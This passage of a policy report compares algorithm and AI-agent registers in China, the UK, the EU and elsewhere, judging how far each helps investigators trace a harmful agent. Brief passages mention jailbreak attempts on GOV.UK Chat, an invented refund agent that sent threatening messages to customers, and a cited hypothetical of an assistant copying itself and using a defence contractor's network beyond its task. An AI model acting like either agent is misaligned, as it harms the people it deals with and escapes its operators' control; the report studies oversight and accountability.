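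The penalties probably explain much of the difference in size between the two registers, but not all of it. China's register covers a huge private market, and its entries come from 3,787 organisations, three quarters of which have filed only one algorithm. Some local governments also pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, which must tempt some companies to file algorithms they could have left out.

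A strict duty does not guarantee accurate entries either. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not observe how Chinese officials check the files, or whether they have enough staff to do so. UK records are unverified, but outsiders can read them and object. People could find out that the DARAT record was out of date because it was public, whereas a similar mistake in the closed part of a Chinese file might remain until an official noticed it.

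Pi and colleagues also discuss a proposal to connect registers to incident reporting so that regulators could trace a harm to a particular system. They raise it as a way to develop the UK register, which has no such connection now.

The UK duty would not help the authority investigating the refund agent, because the travel company is a private business. China's rules would probably have required the company to file before it launched the agent. The contractor might also have had to file, since the system has separate categories for businesses that offer generative AI to the public and those that supply it to other companies. In that case, the authority could have found both companies in the register.

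Even if the system prompt counted as part of the filed information, the company would have had until about 27 March to report the change of 13 March. The update on 16 March would have been well within that deadline, so the entry could have been wrong on the night of the messages without anyone breaking the rules.

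## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

The EU is building a register that will cover private companies as well as public bodies. It is required by the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. The duty to register falls mostly on suppliers and applies only to certain sensitive uses, so most AI agents probably won't be registered.

The Act calls the supplier the provider. According to the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider is often a different company from the model provider. For example, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is the provider of the tool. A firm that pays a contractor to build an agent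 and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. That annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Only systems that fall under Annex III have to be registered.

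### What providers and public bodies enter

Article 49 requires registration, Article 71 requires the European Commission to run the database, and Annex VIII lists the fields. A provider has to register before it puts a system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the provider first registers itself, with proof of identity, and then fills in an online form for each system.

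Some providers use a shorter form. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it is meant for an Annex III area, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider makes this judgement itself, but it still has to register the system. A third form is for public bodies that use high-risk systems. The current fields, from the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, are these:

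| Information | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider that judges its system not high-risk | Public body using a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which system it is | Trade name and an unambiguous reference | Trade name and an unambiguous reference | Web address of the provider's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data used and operating logic | Brief description | No | No |
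| Status, such as in service or recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member States where it is available | Yes | No | No |
| Supporting documents | Declaration of conformity, instructions for use, any certificate | The condition that makes it exempt | Summaries of impact assessments |

Registrants must keep their information up to date, but Annex VIII sets no deadline for doing so. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the database will also hold the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registering a system and can legally represent the company. An investigator could contact these people about an incident.

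A public body must register itself, select the system it uses from the database and register that use. EU institutions and anyone acting on a public body's behalf must do the same. Other deployers have no obligation to register. Recital 131 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, entitles them to do so voluntarily, but most seem to have little reason to.

This division makes sense for supervising a market. If a recruitment tool discriminates, the regulator wants to find the company that built it and stop the sale, and one entry is enough for that. Public bodies have to add their own entries, presumably because they hold power over people who cannot choose another provider. But if a thousand private employers use the same tool, the database may contain only one entry for the tool. A rejected applicant then could not search for the employer's name to find out which tool it used.

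### Restricted entries and national lists

The public will not see entries for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used in those areas. These entries go into a secure section that, under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A court, a consumer authority or a lawyer would have to get the information through one of them.

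The restricted entries are also shorter. They omit the description of a system's data and logic, its certificates, its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use. A police force that uses such a system doesn't have to enter the summaries of its impact assessments. Keeping these entries from the public may be reasonable, for the same reason as the Dutch and UK exceptions for fraud checks. It is less clear why authorities that already have access should get less information. They can demand the missing documents from the provider, but this is an extra step.

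Companies that test a high-risk system on real people before launch must also register the test. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that enforce the Act) can see those records, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

According to the Commission's questions and answers, AI safety components for critical infrastructure (road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity) belong in a national database rather than the EU one. Article 49 states this rule in a single sentence, which doesn't list the fields to record or specify who may read the entries. If one supplier's faulty software ran in power grids across Europe, an investigator might have to ask up to 27 countries, each with its own form.

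### A hiring agent, a purchasing agent and a coding agent

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. In answers to questions from companies, the European Commission says that the general definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents, and that an agent must meet the high-risk rules if it falls into a high-risk class. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary. It also cites an estimate from when it was preparing the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

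Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, which Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls a decisive factor in *High-risk AI systems*. Under the Act, that purpose is established from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents, so what the provider has written about the agent counts for more than the agent's abilities.

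| What the agent is for | What the database would hold |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants for a private employer | The provider's entry |
| Ranking job applicants for a ministry | The provider's entry and the ministry's |
| Booking interview times | Probably a short entry by the provider |
| Ordering supplies for any kind of business | Nothing |
| Writing and running code | Nothing |

A hiring agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants is easy to classify as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The provider would struggle to claim an exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares for a human decision, because the exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover systems that profile people, and judging applicants from their personal details normally involves profiling. An agent that only schedules interviews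 has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

The harder hiring case is an employer that buys a general office assistant and asks it to pick the ten best applicants. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose is treated as the provider of a new high-risk system. The employer would then have to register it and meet a provider's other duties. Many employers will probably not realise this, because someone in the personnel department can trigger these duties just by typing an instruction, without buying or installing anything more.

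The general purchasing agent compares suppliers, places orders and pays for them. None of this is on the Annex III list, so its provider registers nothing. The short form doesn't apply either, since it is for systems in a listed area whose providers claim an exemption. A city council that used the agent wouldn't have to register it, because public bodies' duty to register covers only high-risk systems. The refund agent's provider registers nothing either, since handling refunds is not on the list. The purchasing agent could still empty a bank account by paying a fraudster's invoices.

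A small change of purpose could mean that the purchasing agent has to be registered. For example, the provider would probably have to register it after adding a feature that rated private customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment in instalments, because credit scoring that decides whether somebody can get a loan is a listed use.

The coding agent is probably the most troubling omission, because with ordinary permissions it can do a lot of damage, such as deleting a company's customer records or publishing its passwords. Writing software is not a listed use, even when the software is important. For example, a program that keeps a power grid within safe limits may be a high-risk safety component that belongs in a national database, but the coding agent that wrote it would not appear in any register.

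The outcome could be different if the provider intended the agent to operate the grid software itself. A 2026 amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, provided safety is not at issue. A system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider could well describe its coding agent as a convenience, but an investigator would look at what happens when it fails.

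### What the 2026 amendment changed

That amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), has been in force since 27 July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission originally proposed to remove registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, according to the law firm Cooley. The EU's data protection bodies advised against this, arguing, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports, that it would undermine accountability and public trust. Their concern seems justified, because if a provider had wrongly exempted a system, the database would have had no record of it, and authorities would have had no list of exemptions to check.

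The legislators kept the duty to register systems that providers consider not to be high-risk, but shortened the form. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they reasoned that registration "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability but should cost companies less. They deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. Point 7 was a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering its system not high-risk, and point 9 listed the Member States where the system was available.

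The provider still has to name the legal condition it relies on. A reader can therefore learn that a company claims its agent does only preparatory work, for example, but not why the company thinks so. The provider must keep its full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it, so the loss of point 7 hurts journalists and researchers more than regulators. The loss of point 9 matters more to an investigator, who can no longer use the database to find out which countries an exempt system has reached. Dropping the two points saves providers little work, because they already have the reasons on file and presumably know where they sell.

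The amendment did not change Article 49, which still requires providers of exempt police and border systems to enter the information in point 9, a field that no longer exists.

### Does anyone have to register yet?

The requirement to register Annex III high-risk AI systems in the EU database formally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives that date as the general start of the Act's rules. The amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, but not Article 49, which is in Section 5, or Article 71, which is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* also records that the requirement "formally remains applicable" from August.

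There is no working database yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, an article for the news site Euractiv, that the Commission now appears to be aiming for the second half of 2027. Henning added that companies might still have had to register by 2 August 2026 because the date for the registration article had not moved.

That reading follows the wording of Article 49, but other parts of the Act weaken it. The amendment did postpone Section 1, which defines high-risk systems, so it is unclear which systems the duty could apply to today. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The chapter has several starting dates, but the most natural one to use here is 2 December 2027, the date for Annex III systems. If that date applies,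 a hiring agent launched this month does not have to be registered now and may never have to be.

The form would be difficult to complete in any case. It includes a declaration that the system meets requirements that don't apply yet. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies meet those requirements are unfinished, and the Parliament's researchers counted only one published by October 2026. Public bodies would also have to summarise a fundamental rights assessment that the Act doesn't yet oblige them to carry out. So Article 49 formally applies, but it probably binds almost nobody before December 2027.

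The exemption for older systems may keep some agents out of the database for years after that. A company that launches its hiring agent in November 2027 avoids registration for as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Developers change agents constantly, but it is uncertain whether a new model or a rewritten system prompt would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

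The European Commission has a trial version online. Its home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database, under a small label that reads "POC", for proof of concept. In August 2026 the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page showed 23 systems, each with its own number. They are almost certainly test data. One entry gives "ABC" as the information the system uses, and another gives "TESTING DATA". A medical diagnosis tool is listed under employment. The page also lists systems for managing water and power, which would belong in a national database if they were real.

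The matching list of users, the European Commission's *Deployments*, had 22 entries. Eleven of the 15 on its first page are dated 18 June 2026. The users include "Demo Deployer" and "six-seven", but others have the names of real bodies, such as the municipality of Vienna and Germany's federal police. Someone who found the page through a search engine could easily believe that the German police had used a chatbot that its maker later recalled.

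The database has no genuine entries yet, so no one can judge compliance, completeness or use. Compliance could be better than in the UK, because Member States have to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. But penalties won't help much if companies are unsure whether their systems are high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on this are still a draft, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

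### Reports of serious incidents

Registration happens before a system is in use. Article 73 creates a separate duty for afterwards, under which the provider of a high-risk system has to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
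- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, which also covers harm to health or property that isn't serious. If a hiring agent rejected every applicant over 50, that would probably qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, even though nobody was injured.

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It then has to investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule helps with tracing because the natural reaction to a misbehaving agent is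 to fix it at once, which can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The rule binds the provider, but a deployer may also be able to change the agent's settings.

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups now report serious incidents to the AI Office. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and systems that police forces provide.

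Two hiring agents can therefore have different supervisors. Incident reports go to the AI Office if a large AI company builds the agent on its own model, but to a national authority if a start-up builds it on a rented model, even if the model is the same and both agents fail in the same way. Somebody would have to compare the two reports to notice the shared fault.

The AI Office must promptly pass the information on to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a company with its European office in Ireland reported harm to applicants in Portugal, the Irish authority would receive the information, while the Portuguese authority might have to ask for it. In its own investigations, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep relevant data.

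Article 73 doesn't seem to require a report to cite the system's database entry. It sets out who must report, to whom and how quickly, but doesn't list what the report must contain. The Commission could ask for the entry number in its reporting form, and Latvijas Banka notes that there is also draft guidance on these reports. Adding the number would be an easy improvement, since the trial database already assigns one to every system. Without the number, an authority has to match the report to an entry by the provider's and product's names, which is usually possible but harder when a company sells several similar agents.

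Database entries don't link to incident reports either, because Annex VIII has no field for incidents. At most, a reader might notice that an entry's status has changed to "recalled".

Providers of the purchasing agent and the coding agent have no duty to report under Article 73, because their systems are not high-risk. Their incidents might still reach the AI Office through Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. If a coding agent on one of these models wiped a hospital's records, the model provider might have to report the incident if it found out, but the hospital would have no duty to tell the provider.

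## What existing register entries would tell an investigator

Suppose a law had required the travel company to enter its refund agent in each of these registers. The information the authority finds in each entry on 28 April would depend largely on the form the company had to fill in.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) sets out 32 fields for the national register. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) is a spreadsheet with one sheet for a plain summary for the general public and eight for journalists, researchers and other specialists. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will submit the information listed in Section A of Annex VIII to the AI Act.

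The registers differ in how strictly they require fields to be completed. The Dutch register doesn't publish an entry that lacks a required field, although the ministry says no field is truly mandatory as long as no law requires registration. The UK government asks public bodies to complete every section. In the EU, completing the fields is a legal duty.

### The Dutch, UK and EU forms

| What the investigator needs | Dutch standard | UK template | EU Annex VIII, Section A |
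|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier visible in the action | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exact model version | No field; free text in "Technische werking" | Required: "Model version" | Absent |
| Deployer's legal identity | Required: "Organisatie" | Required: "Organisation or department" | Absent, unless the deployer is also the provider |
| Urgent contact | Absent; general "Contactgegevens" required | Absent; general "Contact email" required | Absent; provider's general contact details required |
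| Supplier | Optional free text: "Leverancier" | Required: "Third party" and "Companies House Number" | Provider required; the provider's own suppliers absent |
| System prompt or a fingerprint of it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tools and permissions | No field; free text in "Technische werking" | No field; free text in "System architecture" | No field; free text on "operating logic" |
| Dated change history | Absent; only the months of "Begindatum" and "Einddatum" | No field, but GOV.UK archives dated versions | Absent |
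| Where logs are kept | Absent | Free text: "Data access and storage" | Absent |

The table leaves out the Eurocities standard and Scotland's register, which offer less to compare. Eurocities, a network of European cities, built its shared *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. Its basic fields include "Responsible organisation", "Department" and "Contact e-mail". It also separates training data from the data a system uses in operation, while the Dutch form puts both in one field. But Peljto and colleagues found that every field in the standard takes free text, so the refund agent's model and tools would appear only if somebody chose to describe them. They also report that Scotland's register has no schema of its own.

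The refund agent's entry in the Dutch register would lead the authority to the travel company and probably to the contractor. The "Leverancier" field is for the external supplier of the algorithm and holds at most 200 characters, so the company that rents out the model could easily be missing. The ministry dropped the national identifier, "Landelijke ID", from the form in version 1.0. It kept "Bron-ID", the organisation's own reference number for the algorithm, but the website never shows it.

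The UK entry would help most. It would include the exact model version, and under the guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, bodies should explain which company supplied which part, including when a supplier bought its model from another company. The authority would therefore have a good chance of finding both the contractor and the model provider.

The contents of the EU entry depend on who counts as the provider. If the travel company runs the agent under its own name, it is the provider, and the entry doesn't mention the contractor. If the contractor sells the agent under its own name, the entry names the contractor but not the travel company, because private deployers don't have to register. Neither entry has a field for the underlying model. Annex VIII requires a reference "allowing the identification and traceability of the AI system", but this identifies a product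 on the market, and the agent doesn't have to include it in its emails.

No form has a field for the system prompt, so the change of 13 March would probably not appear in any of these registers. The update of 16 March would have left a trace. The Dutch Algorithm Register shows the time of an entry's last change to the minute, so the authority would see that somebody had edited the entry after the messages went out, but the form has no field for the entry's earlier contents. In the UK the authority could compare the new version with the archived one, but this would not reveal the prompt change unless somebody had mentioned the prompt in a free-text field.

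Some registered systems are already close to being agents. In June 2025 the Dutch register listed a security tool called Gemini (secLM), which correlates security alerts and, where possible, responds to them automatically. Its summary gives the model family but not the version, and doesn't list the responses the tool may make.

### The entry for GOV.UK Chat

*GOV.UK Chat*, a register entry by the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), is a detailed example of what a public body discloses about a language-model tool. It describes a chatbot that answers questions using the government's published guidance. The chatbot takes no actions for its users, so it isn't an agent.

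The summary gives a name, a description, a link to the privacy notice and a team email address. The ownership fields list the Government Digital Service, its AI team and the Director of Products and Services, who is the "Senior responsible owner". Under "Third party", the department lists Anthropic and its company number but not Amazon, which hosts the model and supplies a second one that helps search the guidance. An investigator who searched the supplier fields for Amazon would miss this tool.

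The next fields describe the chatbot's purpose and use. Under "Human review", the department says that users can check each answer against the linked pages. "Frequency and scale of usage" describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 people.

The technical fields are the most useful part. A reader can follow a question through the system using "System architecture" and the fields on data. The software rejects questions containing phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers. It then searches an index of about 100,000 pages and passes relevant passages to a Claude model. A language model checks the answer before the user sees it. "Model version" gives a precise identifier, which shows that the main model is the 14 May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. The public help page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, explains only that the chatbot uses the same large language model as Claude.

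Under "Data access and storage", the department says it keeps questions, answers and details of individual model responses for 12 months, and that the AI team manages them. The last fields list three assessments from September 2025 and two risks: inaccurate answers and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules).

The entry doesn't include the system prompt. The department says that the system instructs the model to ignore its training data, but doesn't give the wording. Similarly, the description in the Cabinet Office's entry for *Assist*, a writing tool for government communicators, mentions more than 50 ready-made prompts but doesn't reproduce them.

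Suppose a user complains today about a harmful answer that GOV.UK Chat gave last week. The complaint supplies the action and its time. An investigator can find the register entry by searching for the chatbot's name, which works as an identifier because the government has only one chatbot called GOV.UK Chat. But the investigator can't determine from the entry which model and configuration were in use last week, so the tracing stops there.

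The entry shows no update since it was published on 7 October 2025, and it still describes a test that has ended. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that people who sign in to the government's app can now use the chatbot, and that the app had 563,000 registered users. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) states that Claude models power the latest version, but not which ones. Claude Sonnet 4 may still be among them, but an investigator couldn't safely assume so. The chatbot's team has already changed models once, having started with the technology behind ChatGPT. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team has also rebuilt the software around the model since the 2023 prototype.

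The investigator could still learn more by asking the team. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, a code groups each signed-in user's conversations, so staff could probably find the right conversation, and the stored details might show which model produced the answer. Although the register entry is out of date, it shows whom to ask, which records to ask for, and that the request has to arrive within a year.

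GOV.UK Chat is an easy case, however. It has one deployer, one way in and a name that users can see.

### What auditors found missing in Germany and Canada

Germany has no federal register of algorithms. Peljto and colleagues turned the requirements of a 2025 proposal for one, by Lorenz, into checklists and used them to check two existing platforms from the outside. Public bodies describe their AI systems on the first, MaKI, and the second, Plattform Lernende Systeme, presents AI projects from research and industry. They marked each item "Yes", "No", "Partially" or, if an outsider could not tell, "No Access".

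MaKI did well on basic information about systems, with 25 "Yes" marks out of 33. It did much worse on traceability and reporting duties, where 12 of 17 items were marked "No Access" and only two "Yes". These items mostly concern how a platform collects and checks its entries rather than how to trace a harm, but they would help an investigator decide how far to trust an entry. Peljto and colleagues could not find out whether anyone reviewed MaKI's entries, or whether bodies had to update them after a substantial change.

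The totals are a rough guide because every item has equal weight. Peljto and colleagues point out that a missing logo lowers a platform's total as much as missing results from a fundamental rights assessment. An outside auditor also can't tell whether a platform has no review process or has one but hasn't published it.

Their most useful finding for tracing is that the Dutch standard, the Eurocities standard and Lorenz's proposal all lack a field for attaching or linking to a model card or a datasheet. A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, performance and limits, and a datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset. With such a link, ordinary readers could read only the description, while specialists could go on to the technical documents.

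The lack of a dedicated field for model and dataset documentation is a gap, but register entries can already include some of it. The Dutch ministry encourages organisations that use complex models to link to further documentation in "Technische werking". The UK guidance lets bodies attach a card for each dataset, and the GOV.UK Chat entry links to Anthropic's announcement of its Claude 4 models. A dedicated field would mainly make these documents easier to find and their absence easier to notice. It would add little to an investigation of the refund agent. A model card might describe a known weakness in the model, but it covers the model as its developer released it, without the travel company's system prompt and tools.

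Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the register's entries describe the technology, the bureaucracy around it and the judgement of the people who use it. The analysis covers all 409 systems in the register, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Each entry has an ID and fields such as the system's primary users, status, capabilities, data sources, developer and vendor.

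About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Including them is an advantage over the UK register, which leaves out most internal tools. Internal tools can still affect the public. For example, border officers use a tool called Fuzzy Search, which draws on 28 banks of personal information, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review these flags, which might be hints that officers can ignore or might automatically trigger checks.

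Much of the register has the same gap. Departments describe what a system can do and how much time it saves, but rarely how they train staff to use it, when staff may overrule it, or how often it is wrong. This matters for tracing because the way people and software work together may cause harm. If an employee had to approve the refund agent's messages, the authority would want to know how 400 threats were still sent. If no approval was required, the travel company's decision to let the agent send messages unchecked would be part of the explanation.

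Das and colleagues believe that such omissions come with registers in general, not just Canada's. The Dutch and UK forms are evidence against this, at least for the fields. The Dutch form includes "Menselijke tussenkomst" (human intervention), and the UK form includes "Human review" and "Required training". Canada could add similar fields. Whether departments would fill them in candidly is harder to say, because the study examined written entries and did not observe officials at work.

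It also found that Chinook, a publicly criticized tool for processing visa and permit applications, doesn't appear in the register under that name. The government may have left the tool out or listed it under another name. Either way, someone who knew only the name from the news would not find it.

### Readable for citizens, useful to investigators

The designers of these registers could fairly say that they were writing for residents, not investigators. In Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?*, Helsinki calls its register "a window" into the city's AI systems, and Amsterdam wants all residents to have understandable information about how algorithms affect them. The Dutch ministry aims for B1 language, roughly what an intermediate learner can follow. A model identifier or a list of software permissions would not help a resident who wants to know why a camera car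 photographed her street.

More fields could also make entries worse. In user research for the Dutch Algorithm Register, most of the people interviewed found the register clear, easy to use and trustworthy, but fewer empty and badly completed fields came first among their suggested improvements. Adding a dozen technical fields that many organisations would leave blank would make that problem worse. The cities that started registers early told Cities Today that they already struggled with the staff time required and with confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts.

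Security is another reason to limit what is published. Users made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during its two pilots. The safeguards stopped all of them, but publishing the system prompt might make later attempts easier. The UK guidance describes obscurity as a weak defence, which is a good argument for publishing general descriptions of a system but a weaker one for publishing the exact instructions an attacker would try to get around.

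These objections mostly concern what a register shows to the public, and a register can hold more than it shows. The UK standard has had separate public and specialist parts from the start (Data in Government, *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?*, 2021). In the technical part, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021) called for only the type of model, while the current form calls for the version. The public summary has the same four fields as in 2021, so the extra detail has not cluttered the part that most people read.

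The Dutch register likewise has fields that it never displays, and Lorenz's proposal divides its 30 fields into public and internal ones. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Algorithm Reporting Standard* describes the government's separate format for technical reports, which is based on model cards. The ministry could link such a report to the public entry through a hidden field like "Bron-ID".

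Keeping an entry current is harder than keeping it readable. The UK guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months, which is often enough for a resident who wants to know what a chatbot is for. It also advises them to have senior leaders and communications staff approve a record before publication. This approval is sensible for text that journalists may quote, but it is far too slow for tracking a system prompt that somebody can rewrite in an evening. It may also encourage a department to polish details that an investigator needs to see unedited.

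One register can probably serve both purposes, but the public description and the technical part need separate forms and approval processes. The public description can go through the usual checks and change a few times a year. The technical part should have restricted access, and the deployer's software should update it automatically whenever the configuration changes. Customers of the travel company could then read two plain sentences about the refund agent, while the authority could open the same entry and see that somebody had changed the system prompt at 18:00 on 13 March.

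## What should count as one registered agent

A register needs a rule for what counts as one agent. Suppose the contractor in the invented case sold its refund agent as a ready-made product to 2,000 companies, including the travel company. The register could hold one entry for the product, one for each company, or one for each conversation with a customer.

Agents are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network, but by then the small agents no longer exist.

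Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals. Thick identification is much harder because agents can split, merge and copy themselves, and outsiders have to guess their goals from their behaviour. A register for tracing can avoid most of this problem by counting what people set up instead of trying to tell agents apart by their goals.

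### From one model to 365 million sessions

At least six units could count as one registered agent. One is the model, and another is the product, which is an agent that a supplier packages for many customers. A deployment is one deployer's use of an agent for one purpose. A configuration version is the exact state of a deployment's prompt, tools and settings between two changes. An instance is one running copy of the agent, and a session is one bounded period of its activity, such as a conversation with a customer.

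Suppose each of the 2,000 companies uses the product for refunds, bookings and complaints, with a separate configuration for each task. That makes 6,000 deployments. If every configuration changes once a week, there are 312,000 configuration versions a year. If each company's agents together handle 500 sessions a day, there are a million sessions a day, or 365 million a year.

| Unit | Number | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
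|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | This model from other models | Products built on the same model |
| Product | 1 | The contractor's agent from a competitor's | The 2,000 companies using it |
| Deployment | 6,000 | The travel company's refund agent from its booking agent | The agent before and after a prompt change |
| Configuration version | 312,000 a year | The agent before and after 18:00 on 13 March | Sessions under the same version |
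| Instance | Varies with traffic | One running copy from another | Customers served by the same copy |
| Session | 365 million a year | One customer's conversation from another's | Single actions within the conversation |

A register of models could still be useful for other reasons. Hadfield proposes a confidential one for the most advanced models, so that governments can learn what companies are building. But two agents built on the same model would share an entry, even if one behaved well and the other threatened customers.

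### What belongs in the register and what belongs in the logs

Six thousand entries for one product would be slightly more than China's whole algorithm register had in 2025. The UK guidance allows three to five hours for writing a record, so 6,000 entries would take 18,000 to 30,000 hours. Writing a record for each configuration version would take at least 936,000 hours a year.

People can't record 312,000 versions a year, but software can, since that is only about 36 an hour. The deployer's software should therefore add each configuration version to the register as a dated line under the deployment's entry. In this example an average version covers about 1,170 sessions, so an investigator who knows which version was faulty has a manageable number to check.

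The number of sessions alone doesn't rule out registering them. A million a day is about 12 a second, and Arbel and colleagues point out that browsers already verify billions of website certificates daily. Privacy is a better objection, because a central list of sessions could show the government when people contacted which company. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that timestamps and details of activity can help third parties identify users. The list would also be repetitive, because all 1,170 sessions under one version share a deployer, a model and a system prompt. They differ in what the agent read and did, which is recorded in the logs.

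Instances belong in the logs too. RebelAdmin, a practitioner's blog on Microsoft's identity software, recommends one identity per "logical agent" and advises that running several replicas of the same code is scaling, which doesn't call for new identities. If traffic doubles, the travel company may run twice as many copies without changing the agent. An investigator might still need to know that one copy missed an update, but a log can record which copy handled a session.

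### A type of aircraft and a tail number

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues compare an identifier for an AI system to an aircraft's tail number. The tail number identifies one Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance and incident history. An identifier can also link to facts about all Boeing 747s.

They apply the same idea to information about AI. Some information concerns a whole system, such as every incident involving one dated version of GPT-4. Some concerns a group of instances, such as those whose system prompts contain harmful instructions. The rest concerns a single instance, such as its earlier incidents. Someone investigating the refund agent would want all three kinds, because the threats might come from a fault in the product, a prompt that several companies copied, or something that happened in one conversation.

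Their "instance" is closer to one user's chat session than to a running copy. The identifier they sketch has one part for the system and one for the instance. This works for ChatGPT, where one company runs the system for everybody, but it leaves out the travel company, which comes between the contractor's product and the customer's conversation. They discuss chains of companies but mostly leave them for future work.

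The aircraft comparison works better for a register if the product corresponds to the aircraft type, the deployment to an individual aircraft and the session to a flight. Aviation authorities don't issue a new tail number for every flight, which suggests that a register shouldn't create a new entry for every session. The comparison is weaker on copying, because agents can be copied much faster than aircraft can be built.

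Microsoft's directory for agents already has a similar structure. A "blueprint" names the organisation that built the agent (Microsoft calls it the verified publisher), and each agent identity made from the blueprint has its own permissions and appears under its own name in audit logs. One blueprint might have an identity for each department, and Microsoft expects tens to low hundreds of identities per blueprint. Microsoft warns that if an attacker steals a blueprint's credentials, every identity under it is affected. An investigator would therefore want to go from one agent to its blueprint, and then to every other agent made from it.

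### Products or deployments?

Registering products takes little work. The contractor knows the technology better than its customers do, fills in one form, and may not have to change the product's name or purpose for years. The EU database will mostly work this way.

The entry leaves out 2,000 companies. The contractor could hand over its client list, and often that would be enough. But the contractor may have gone out of business or given the software away, and a client list wouldn't show that the travel company had rewritten the prompt. Companies that build agents for their own use may have no product to register.

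Registering deployments gives the authority a responsible party for each one, which meets Hadfield's demand for somebody to sue. A deployment is the smallest unit for which somebody makes a new decision to take on that responsibility. Deployments also suit financial guarantees. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a top tier of registration that requires a surety bond, a guarantor's promise to pay if the registrant doesn't, and arranging a new bond for every session would be impractical.

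The strongest argument against registering each deployment separately is the number of deployments. Microsoft says it has more than 100,000 agents inside the company, about 70 times the number of entries in the Dutch national register. Many may be of little interest to an investigator, and a public register could easily fill up with abandoned experiments. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that Microsoft's internal inventory helps administrators find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner.

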